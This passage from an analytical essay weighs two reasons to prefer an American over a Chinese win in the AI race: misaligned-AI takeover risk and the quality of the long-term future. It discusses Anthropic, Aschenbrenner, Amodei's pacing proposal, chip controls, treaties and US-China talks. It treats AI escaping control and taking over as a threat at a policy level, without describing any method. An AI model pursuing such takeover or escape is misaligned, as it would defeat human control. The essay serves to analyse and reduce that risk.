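The evidence that China isn't racing has limits too. Rendall and colleagues rely mainly on English-language journalism and commentary, and a government's public actions can't rule out a secret programme. China may also appear not to be racing only because it lacks the chips. On balance, China is clearly competing in AI, but there is little public evidence that its leaders have made superintelligence a national goal. US policy isn't entirely consistent. A congressional commission proposed an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and President Trump has said that whoever wins AI wins. But his government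 has also allowed Nvidia to sell China better chips.

An American belief that China is racing can do harm even if China isn't. In the simplest version of Armstrong and colleagues' model, a fully hostile team that expects an equally hostile rival accepts a 50 per cent risk of disaster. The team would accept the same risk if the rival had never entered the race, as long as the team didn't know that.

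The belief could also be self-fulfilling. Chinese leaders who hear that America wants superintelligence to dominate them have a good reason to start a programme of their own. Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) predicts that the race between the two countries will intensify as AGI gets closer. That may well be right, but the prediction could itself help cause a race if many officials in both capitals believe it.

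## How participants in the debate weigh the two concerns

People who want America to win the AI race often cite both concerns at once, so it is hard to tell how much each one matters to them. It would help to know whether they would still want America to win if researchers had solved alignment, so that any superintelligence would do what its owners wanted. It would also help to know whether they would still want this if America and China would govern the future equally well.

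If alignment is solved, both takeover risks are zero and D equals 1 − v. If the two governments are equally good, v is 1 and D equals (p_C − p_U)(1 − a). In the first example, D falls from 0.22 to 0.20 with alignment solved and to 0.10 with equally good governments. An American win is better in both cases, so either reason alone would be enough to prefer it.

Whether a reason is enough to justify a policy is a different question from whether it is the larger stake, and a very damaging policy might need both reasons. In the first example, if securing an American win did damage of 0.21, it would be just worthwhile with both reasons but not with only one.

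If both changes were made together, D would be zero, and anyone who still wanted America to win would have to have some other reason, such as patriotism, profit or ordinary military security.

### Four answers on LessWrong

In October 2025, a LessWrong user posted the question *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win*. X risk, or existential risk, is the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent disaster. The user doubted that the US government would be more willing than China's to stop a dangerous project.

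One participant replied that, in their experience, most people who fear a Chinese win do so mainly because they think Chinese control would make the far future much less valuable, not because they think American control would make AI takeover less likely.

Another participant gave somewhat more weight to safety than to the fear of a superintelligence that obeyed the CCP. In this participant's view, a bigger lead would let America spend more time on safety without needing China's cooperation. But the participant considered both concerns substantial and would not have been surprised to rank them the other way round six months later.

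A third participant guessed that perhaps two-fifths of the harm from a Chinese win would come from a higher risk of AI takeover, and the rest from a worse far future if no takeover happened.

These last two people may not disagree, because they were addressing different questions, and the more important concern can differ between them. One was explaining support for policies that would increase America's lead, and the other was estimating the harm from a Chinese win.

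The guess of two-fifths and three-fifths also leaves open how bad a Chinese win would be. Suppose the average takeover risk is 35 per cent and an AI-run future is worth nothing. If v is 0.92, a Chinese win has to add about 3.6 percentage points of takeover risk to produce this split, and D is about 0.09. If v is 0.5, it has to add about 29 points, and D is about 0.54. Two people who accept the same split could therefore differ sixfold on how much better an American win would be than a Chinese one.

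The participant who made the guess added that it depended on whether one counted the risk from a close race, because China is more likely to win if the race is close, and a close race probably raises takeover risk. In the earlier illustrative estimates, narrow leads caused three-eighths of the extra takeover risk after a Chinese win. Leaving out that risk would reduce the takeover share from 40 per cent to about 29 per cent.

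A fourth participant suspected that people often had some other reason and picked whichever justification their listener would find most convincing. This participant had several times heard the same person name takeover risk as the central concern on one occasion and Chinese values on another. Someone else reported a different experience, so the evidence is anecdotal and disputed. A speaker can also honestly hold both reasons and mention the one a listener cares about, but it is misleading to call each the main reason in turn.

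The longest reply in the discussion listed some less obvious reasons. American safety advocates may have more influence over American companies than Chinese ones, and if they persuaded the American companies to pause, a bigger lead would let the pause last longer. China might also be more willing to accept an international ban if America were ahead, because warnings about extinction from a country that was losing could look like an excuse to take away China's advantage.

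Both reasons concern takeover risk, because they disappear if alignment is solved. But the argument about influence depends on who is making it, and a safety researcher in Beijing with friends at DeepSeek could use it to prefer a Chinese win. The list's writer also suspected that some advocates simply wanted their own country to come first, even in a "race-to-suicide".

### People who care mainly about one concern

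One commenter on *China Derangement Syndrome*, a LessWrong post criticising American fears of Chinese conquest, expects that governments may divide up space. The commenter wants America to have more bargaining power because the Chinese parts might be illiberal, and mass surveillance might lock in the Chinese Communist Party's ideology. This worry about the far future would remain even if alignment were solved.

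Another commenter on the post cared less about whether a country would dominate others than about whether it would build safe AGI. They asked if there were good arguments that China would be better at this. Someone replied that China at least seems to have a central policy, which would help if AI were unsafe without intelligent central management. A different commenter thought no Chinese company took alignment as seriously as even OpenAI, let alone Anthropic. This disagreement would matter just as much if both countries would govern equally well.

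*Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* sets takeover aside from the start by assuming that AGI exists and the person asking has survived it. It then considers what life would be like for a non-citizen under each system. The writer did not find it obvious which country to cheer for.

The two concerns can also pull one person in opposite directions. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* asks whether people should want China to lead if superintelligence is far more likely to escape control than to obey. If it obeyed, the writer broadly agrees with Anthropic that China would use it in awful ways. The writer feels firmly opposed to a Chinese win in either case, but distrusts this feeling as partly the product of Western media and culture.

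### Aschenbrenner's case for an American lead

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness*, a widely read 2024 essay, that American leadership mattered for both concerns. He wrote that the "torch of liberty" would not survive if Xi got AGI first. He added that, realistically, American leadership was also "the only path to safe AGI".

If alignment were solved, the claim about liberty would still hold. It might even become stronger, because Xi could rely on his AI to obey him. The claim about safety would no longer be needed.

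If the two countries would govern equally well, only the safety claim would be left. It holds that a country needs a comfortable lead to be careful without falling behind, and that the leading country should be the United States. Aschenbrenner's idea of using part of the lead for alignment work supports only the first point, because a comfortable Chinese lead would give Chinese developers the same opportunity.

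He could reply that America was already ahead, so extending its lead was the easiest way for anyone to get a comfortable one. That argument is reasonable, but it depends on who is leading. If China moved well ahead, the same reasoning would favour letting it stay there, unless American developers were more likely to make good use of the time a lead provides.

Soon after publishing the essay, Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the fund now manages over $1.5 billion. He had called for a trillion-dollar build-out of computing power and energy, so he stands to gain if people follow his advice. But someone who sincerely believed his forecast might well make the same investments.

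### Two arguments in Anthropic's paper

In May 2026 Anthropic described two scenarios for 2028. In one, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, the gap is growing, and democracies set the rules for AI. In the other, Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China has put them to use faster than America has. The CCP is using them for repression and hacking, while Chinese companies sell cheap systems around the world.

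Most of the paper's argument would still hold if alignment were solved, because it concerns AI that does what the Chinese government wants. Anthropic points to facial recognition in Xinjiang and to DeepSeek models that the Chinese military uses to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also imagines a Chinese company building a model as good as Claude Mythos Preview before an American one did. The CCP could then have used the model to find software vulnerabilities and break into American infrastructure.

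Much less of Anthropic's argument would hold if both countries would govern equally well. Its two paragraphs on how a close race discourages caution would still apply, but they support a wide lead for either country. Its figures on Chinese companies' weaker safety practices would be a reason to prefer an American lead, though they mainly concern people misusing AI.

Anthropic also argues that America can best influence safety in China from well ahead, but Transformer reports a reason to doubt this. Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in 2025 when the White House published its AI plan, which opens by describing a race for "global dominance". A Chinese participant at a meeting there said that this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. That is only one person's remark, and it was about America's stated aim rather than the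 size of its lead. Still, a lead may give America less influence if China thinks America wants it in order to dominate.

The lead in Anthropic's good scenario is also still growing in 2028. Anthropic says the lead gives democracies "breathing room" to set rules, but doesn't describe companies giving up some of it to study a dangerous system. Someone worried mainly about takeover would want to know how much of the 12-to-24-month lead companies would be willing to give up. Amodei comes closer to answering this in his later essays on slowing frontier AI development.

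The paper is less clear about how much a win would affect the far future. Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no finish line, which would give the loser chances to recover and should bring v closer to 1. But it also says that policymakers' decisions this year will determine the future of transformative AI, and it expects a lead to strengthen itself by attracting allies, customers and talent. A reader who accepts the second view should expect a Chinese win to do more lasting harm.

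### Politicians and executives

When politicians and executives talk about beating China, they usually focus on values and power. The Republican senator Ted Cruz has said that AI will reflect the winner's values, and that a Chinese win would make it a tool for global surveillance and control. Sam Altman has contrasted a future in which America and its allies spread AI's benefits with one in which authoritarian governments use AI to entrench themselves. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called Chinese global dominance "the single greatest risk of AI" in an essay against safety regulation. None of these arguments depends on AI being misaligned, and Andreessen ranks that risk below Chinese dominance.

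Participants often assume, rather than argue, that one government is better. *About the US vs. China argument*, another LessWrong discussion, asks whether anyone has made a case that the Americans are the good guys. One participant had offered a reason but acknowledged that it could easily be wrong and that the question deserved much more analysis.

Some reasons for wanting America to win would remain even if alignment were solved and both countries would govern equally well. David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said that winning meant having the world run on American technology rather than Chinese. American companies would profit from that no matter how safe or well governed China was. His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent AGI a distraction. Someone who believes that can still want America to sell the most chips and software, but probably isn't thinking about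 who will control superintelligence.

These goals are legitimate, since governments are supposed to look after their own economies and armies. But they give Americans a reason to prefer an American win without giving Kenyans or Brazilians one.

### When the winner hardly matters

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, think it hardly matters which country builds superintelligence. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that a superintelligence built with anything like today's methods would kill everyone. They want an international agreement to stop anyone from building it.

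Their conclusion depends entirely on takeover risk. Their case for a ban would disappear if alignment were solved, but learning that America and China would govern equally well wouldn't change it. They don't have to think the two governments are equally good, because the winner makes little difference to D when takeover is nearly certain.

People who share this pessimism disagree about whether an American lead is useful. Some would gladly let American companies lose ground if it delayed AGI by three years. Others think American control of the chip supply would make a ban easier to negotiate and enforce.

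A commenter on *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* thinks much of the wider argument arises because people weigh the dangers differently. Those who expect the winner to gain a decisive strategic advantage can make a case for racing, though the commenter considers it sloppy and thinks they should regret having to race. Those who expect AI to be very hard to control see the race as a competition for "the privilege of killing everyone".

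### Mistakes in adding up the risks

AI takeover could be the greatest danger humanity faces without being the main reason to fear a Chinese win, because the total risk of takeover may be much larger than the difference in risk between the two winners. It is easy to confuse the total risk with this difference. Suppose the risk is 50 per cent after an American win and 52 per cent after a Chinese one, v is 0.9, and an AI-run future is worth nothing. The risk of takeover then halves the expected value of an American win, but future quality accounts for 72 per cent of the difference in value between the two wins.

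Another common mistake is to count the same harm twice. This is easy to do with "takeover", because people also use the word for human takeover. In the October 2025 discussion, someone asked whether the person who guessed two-fifths was using the word in that sense, and that person clarified that the guess covered only misaligned AI.

The confusion can change which stake looks larger. In the first example, v is 0.8, a value that already allows for the chance of a human takeover. If a voter also adds ten percentage points to p_C for that possibility, D rises from 0.22 to 0.30, and the takeover share rises from 41 to 60 per cent.

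The same fact can properly count towards both stakes if it causes two different harms. Censorship, for example, might raise takeover risk by silencing a worried engineer and also lower v by holding back moral progress.

### Using China to win other arguments

There is good evidence that companies invoke China to get policies they want for other reasons. According to a New Yorker report recounted in Transformer, Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars of government money to keep up. One official concluded that the claim was a sales pitch. China's main plan for AI today, the AI+ Initiative, doesn't mention AGI, according to Transformer.

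The argument has since appeared in campaigns on many subjects. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. In 2024 Andreessen's investment firm, Andreessen Horowitz, paid for a website that said a California bill requiring safety tests for powerful models would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and cited China in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright restrictions on training data.

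Companies also cite the race to defend opposite policies. Nvidia, which sells chips, says America wins by sharing its technology with the world. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, says America should restrict their access to chips. Each company's position fits its commercial interests, but both could be sincere, and one of them could be right.

In campaigns against safety rules, the fear of a Chinese-led future is more useful than the fear of AI takeover. A company that told legislators its systems might escape human control would give them a reason to require more testing.

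The strength of the China argument in these campaigns also depends on how much the rules would slow American companies. Astral Codex Ten put the cost of testing under proposed American rules at about a thousandth of that of training a large model. People at AI companies suggested that staff time, complexity and delay would bring it to about 1 per cent. If that slowed a company's progress by 1 per cent, it would lose less than four days a year, compared with a lead over China of roughly six months. *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that such estimates assume the testing is separate from the rest of a company's work. But even a 5 per cent slowdown would set a company back only about 18 days a year.

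People can quickly turn news of Chinese progress into an argument against regulation. When Kimi K3, an open-weight Chinese model, topped an American coding leaderboard in July 2026, Sacks cited it to argue against regulation and bans on data centres, according to *How to Crush the China/US Leadership*, a newsletter article for competitive debaters. A leaderboard result can show that the race is close, but not that regulation made it close or that a closer race calls for less caution.

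Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), has close links with Anthropic and has paid for some of the policy research behind American export controls. The article draws on a paper Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote, so it is not independent support for his view that Americans largely invented the story of a Chinese race for lasting dominance. The article also accepts that some people who warn about China are sincere. The lobbying is a reason to check their claims, which could still be true.

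Opponents of racing also choose arguments for their persuasive effect. *Please Don't Win the AI Race* sets misalignment aside and makes a geopolitical case because its writer thinks warnings about AI don't appeal intuitively to people without technical training. The writer says this openly, so readers know the geopolitical case isn't the writer's only reason for opposing the race.

### What a poll would have to ask

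*China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* says most people in the West would probably rather America won, though its author had not seen a survey on this. The polls people cite in this debate often ask about something else. The American poll on whether to develop superintelligence and Karnofsky's survey of specialists both concern the total risk, not how much it depends on who wins. Gallup's approval ratings measure what people think of each government now.

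A poll could separate the two concerns by asking people which country they want to win, then asking again assuming that AI will reliably obey its owners, and again assuming that both countries would govern equally well. A fourth question would combine the assumptions. Americans who still chose America on that question would probably be doing so out of loyalty to their own country. Pollsters could put the same questions to people in China and in countries outside the race.

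## Choosing between speeding up, holding a lead and slowing down together

A government can subsidise its own companies, restrict exports or negotiate with its rival, but it can't simply choose which country wins. Each of these policies may change which country is likely to win, how likely an AI takeover is, or both. To compare them, we also need to estimate the chance that America wins.

In the first example, the takeover risk was 30 per cent after an American win and 40 per cent after a Chinese one, a Chinese-led future was worth 0.8, and an AI-run future was worth nothing. An American win is then worth 0.70 and a Chinese win 0.48. If America has an 80 per cent chance of being first, the average is 0.8 × 0.70 + 0.2 × 0.48 = 0.656. The table compares the results of three policies, using invented figures for their effects.

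| Policy | Chance America is first | Takeover risk if America wins | Takeover risk if China wins | Expected value | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 80% | 30% | 40% | 0.656 | |
| Crash programme to win | 90% | 30% | 40% | 0.678 | 0.022 |
| Longer American lead | 80% | 25% | 40% | 0.696 | 0.040 |
| Joint slowdown | 70% | 20% | 30% | 0.728 | 0.072 |

The crash programme's gain would disappear if its haste raised takeover risk by about 2.2 percentage points, whichever country won. That margin is small, because the earlier estimates put the effect of haste in a close race at four points. With those estimates (31 and 37.4 per cent for takeover risk, and 0.92 for a Chinese-led future), an increase of little more than one point would cancel the gain.

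The longer lead does not make America more likely to be first, and it gains more than the crash programme only if American developers spend the extra time on safety. The joint slowdown gains the most. It makes a Chinese win more likely, which subtracts a little over 0.02, but it also lowers the takeover risks, which adds more than 0.09.

The future-quality stake is larger in this example, but the stakes measure how much it matters which country wins, and the crash programme changes the winner in only one case in ten. Lower takeover risks help whichever country wins. Someone who wants an American win mainly for the sake of the far future can therefore have a better reason to support a slowdown than a crash programme.

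### What would change the order

A low v would weaken the case for the slowdown. The chance of an American-led future under human control is 56 per cent with or without the slowdown, which makes America less likely to win but safer if it does. The slowdown helps only by raising the chance of a Chinese-led future under human control from 12 to 21 per cent, which lowers the chance of AI takeover by the same nine points. Someone who thought that Chinese-led future worthless would gain nothing from the slowdown.

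If the crash programme adds no takeover risk, it is the best of the three policies when v is below about 0.47. If it adds two percentage points, it is best only when v is below about 0.19, and the longer lead is best when v is between 0.19 and 0.44. Few people who have thought about lasting control should put v below 0.47. Even someone who rates a future under lasting Chinese control at 0.1 would do so only if they thought a Chinese win had more than a 59 per cent chance of leading to it.

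A slowdown that China secretly broke would also reverse the order. Suppose America stayed careful but China raced, which raised China's takeover risk back to 40 per cent and cut America's chance of being first to 40 per cent. The future would be worth 0.608, which is 0.048 less than with no slowdown. With these figures, an agreement is better than nothing unless a breach is more than 60 per cent likely, but it is better than a longer American lead only if a breach is less than about 27 per cent likely. For someone who puts v at 0.5, that second limit is 3 per cent, so the people who most fear a Chinese-led future have the most reason to insist on good monitoring.

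Chinese leaders would also worry about American cheating. If America secretly raced, its chance of being first might rise to 95 per cent, but its takeover risk would return to 30 per cent. The future would then be worth 0.693, compared with 0.728 if both sides kept to the slowdown. An American with these inputs would have no reason to cheat, but one who put v below 0.6 would.

The best choice also depends on the size of the risk. If the takeover risks were only 3 and 4 per cent, the crash programme would gain 0.020, while a slowdown that removed the risk completely but lowered America's chance of being first to 70 per cent would gain only 0.010. With the higher risks, a slowdown could cut them by less than ten points and still be the better choice. It would have to cut them by at least 2.3 points to be worthwhile and by at least 6.6 to beat the longer lead.

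### Chip export controls

Limits on selling advanced chips to China can appeal both to people concerned about the far future and to people concerned about AI takeover. They slow Chinese developers, which makes an American win more likely and lengthens the American lead. In January 2026, Amodei said that restricting chip sales would give democratic countries a "buffer" to build AI more carefully, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Warns of A.I.’s Direst Risks* (2026).

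If controls raised America's chance of being first to 85 per cent and cut the takeover risk after an American win by three percentage points, the gain would be about 0.037. Roughly 0.011 would come from the change in who wins and 0.026 from the lower risk. If American companies used their longer lead only to go faster, the 0.026 would disappear.

The evidence that export controls slow China down is fairly good. Anthropic, which has an interest in the answer, reports that executives at top Chinese developers name the shortage of computing power as a main constraint and blame export controls for it. In 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, cited projections by the Institute for Progress that America would add 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. Selling China the chips then under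 discussion would have cut the advantage to about two to one.

Alexander expected Beijing to develop its own chips whatever America sold, so he disagreed with people who think selling chips to China would stop it from learning to make them. China's reluctance to buy Nvidia's H200 chips fits his expectation.

A more serious objection is that controls provoke the race they are meant to win. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a technology analyst's essay in The Cairo Review from around mid-2025, argues that American controls treat AI as a contest with a single winner and have blocked progress on international safety rules. China's network of AI safety organisations made its debut at a summit in Paris in February 2025, so there were Chinese organisations to talk to about safety. The essay also quotes Amodei's 2017 warning that a race between the two countries could create "the perfect storm for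 safety catastrophes".

The claim about blocked progress now looks too strong, since the two governments agreed to a dialogue on AI in September 2026 while the controls were still in force. The essay's warning about Taiwan is harder to dismiss. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to AGI and were using Taiwanese-made chips that China couldn't buy, it might act against the island when it otherwise wouldn't. Stefan Bauschard raises a similar problem in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), asking how China would react if America gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants.

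Anthropic points out that Beijing began its big chip programmes years before the controls. So the controls didn't create China's wish for self-sufficiency, though they may well have strengthened it. In the example, the controls would do more harm than good only if the racing they provoked added more than 3.8 points to takeover risk, whoever won. If American companies didn't use the longer lead for safety, that threshold would fall to 1.1 points.

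The American controls also burden other countries. The Cairo Review essay describes Japan and the Netherlands as unwilling participants in them. On 16 November 2026 Washington announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using American chips in foreign data centres. According to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but companies with headquarters in America are exempt. A Brazilian company that has never dealt with China might reasonably resent this.

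### What safety rules cost the American lead

Alexander estimates that California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law would add about 1 per cent to the cost of training a model. They would mainly require the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if so.

He allowed another 1 per cent for what campaigners were likely to ask for next, such as outside audits and location tracking for chips. Under all these rules, an American company that could otherwise train a model ten times as big as China's best could train one about 9.8 times as big.

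Alexander equated a tenfold advantage in computing power with a lead of one to two years. If each doubling of the advantage adds the same amount of time, the rules would shorten America's lead by three to six days. Chip sales might have cut the advantage to two to one, which would have shortened the lead by eight to 17 months. Even if he underestimated the effect of the rules by a factor of ten, they would shorten the lead by only one or two months.

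In the example, a rule that lowered the takeover risk after an American win by one percentage point would be worth having unless it also lowered America's chance of being first by about 3.5 points. A delay of a few days seems unlikely to do that.

Some safety rules might help America compete. Rules that make companies secure their data centres keep out spies and also stop AI from escaping, and tracking chips would make them harder to smuggle. Alexander also thinks American rules could help people in China who are arguing for safety. He is more worried about laws such as Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which requires institutions that use AI for decisions to check every year for discrimination. Such laws could discourage schools, hospitals and small businesses from using AI at all, and he expects China to be strongest at putting AI to use.

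His estimate applies only to modest rules. He accepts that much stricter rules could slow America substantially, and that this would matter more once China could make enough good chips of its own, probably in the 2030s.

### Pacing the frontier

In September 2026 Amodei proposed going well beyond such rules. His essay linked to *Pacing the Frontier*, an employees' letter from the same year, and set out three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the same access as employees. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on how fast they advance. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

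Amodei thinks calls for a pause made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling dangerous ones. He thinks today's models can teach researchers a great deal. He also thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if companies used the time for alignment.

An Anthropic co-founder wants tighter limits on chips, model theft and distillation to keep America ahead while it slows down, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, an opinion column, describes a tension between asking America to slow down and asking it to widen its lead.

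The two aims can be compatible. Suppose American companies slowed down alone and cut their takeover risk from 30 to 25 per cent. In the example, this would be worthwhile as long as America's chance of being first, initially 80 per cent, stayed above about 65 per cent. If chip controls kept that chance at 80 per cent, the result would be the same as for the longer American lead in the table.

But the column also gives a reason to doubt that China would go along. In the race model by Roussel and colleagues, a laggard may sprint while the leader pauses, and the columnist says a greater fear of disaster prevents this, not a shortage of chips. Amodei spent three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident information with Beijing. However, a shortage of chips may also discourage a sprint, since it would presumably make one less likely to succeed.

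His language may not help either. *Anthropic CEO's China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation* (Falcucci), a policy adviser's letter to a Singapore newspaper, cites a study which found that describing an adversary negatively makes the public less willing to cooperate with it against a shared threat. Falcucci admits that the study wasn't about leaders. Still, the first reaction from Beijing's side was hostile. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, which called the proposal an attempt "to curb China's AI development".

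President Trump rejected the idea as well, although the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind had quickly endorsed it. In November Amodei proposed to Congress an outline for a law that would require companies to assess risks, submit to tests and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. It would also pace the development of the most advanced models and limit how fast AI could improve itself. Such a law could reduce the risk after an American win, but it wouldn't bind China.

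### Treaties and joint projects

Amodei's proposal for working with China has four levels, according to the New Indian Express column. The lowest is a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, the third is a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the highest is a full pause.

The higher levels would be harder to check. The columnist compares them with the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, because nobody could reliably detect underground tests from a distance. The arms agreements that Amodei takes as a model limited missiles, which satellites can count, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

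Chips are easier to count than ideas, so a treaty could limit how much computing power each side uses for training. Yudkowsky and Soares's institute has drafted one in which the United States and China would lead a coalition that caps the size of training runs and tracks chips to check for cheating. The campaign group Pause AI also wants an international pause, enforced by a treaty that China would have to sign. Alexander notes that devices that report a chip's location, which some people want for catching smugglers, would be a key technology for monitoring such a pause. People who want export controls and people who want a pause could therefore support the same devices.

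Inspectors inside companies could learn more than they could by counting chips. But America would have to let Chinese inspectors into its companies, or both countries would have to trust a third party, and neither has agreed to anything like that.

For a pessimist, even a treaty with a substantial risk of cheating may look far better than racing. If the takeover risks are 95 and 96 per cent, a crash programme that raises America's chance of being first to 90 per cent gains about 0.002. A slowdown that cuts both risks by ten points gains 0.092, about 50 times as much. The same treaty would gain little in the view of someone who puts the risks at 3 and 4 per cent.

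The two countries could also build advanced AI together in an international project. Neither would then have to fear losing, which would remove the main reason to cut corners. If someone rates a future shaped by such a compromise at 0.9, a joint project is better than no change when its takeover risk is below about 27 per cent, and better than the joint slowdown when that risk is below about 19 per cent.

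A joint project would put the most powerful AI in one place, where a faction could try to seize it, and would leave no rival developers to notice its mistakes. The partners would also have to share the secrets that export controls and security rules now protect. People outside both countries might prefer a joint project to a win by either country, but only if they had a say in it. Premier Li's proposal for an international organisation shows that China is willing to talk about shared institutions, though he proposed cooperation on AI in general rather than a single project to build AGI.

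### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two governments have so far agreed to much less than any of this. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026 (China Daily, *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Presidents Trump and Xi then met in Washington without reaching a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026), but American officials announced plans for a line on which each side could report AI incidents. The White House also said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

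Within a week, The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reported that the president had turned down calls for cooperation. His officials continued to pursue it anyway. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries expected to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. That exchange could matter more than the incident line, because testing can prevent an accident, while a warning usually comes after one has begun.

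As of 17 November, the talks had not yet taken place. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither side had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. A government might hesitate to use the channel, since reporting an escaped system would reveal to its rival how advanced that system was.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the new chip rule. Xi called for closer coordination so that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to Bessent, both presidents agreed that AI should never launch a major military operation without human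 involvement. This agreement addresses one way an AI race could start a war but does little about AI that escapes from a company's computers. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor the agreement, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

Modest agreements can still be worth making because they require little sacrifice. If shared testing methods and prompt warnings cut the takeover risk by one percentage point for both countries, the gain in the example would be nearly 0.01. That is more than two-fifths of the gain from the crash programme, and America's chance of being first would stay the same.

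The chip dispute could still undo this progress. China's commerce ministry has threatened countermeasures against the November rule, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump has suggested that America might sell China Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips in two or three years, once better ones exist. The presidents planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December, less than a month before their trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.
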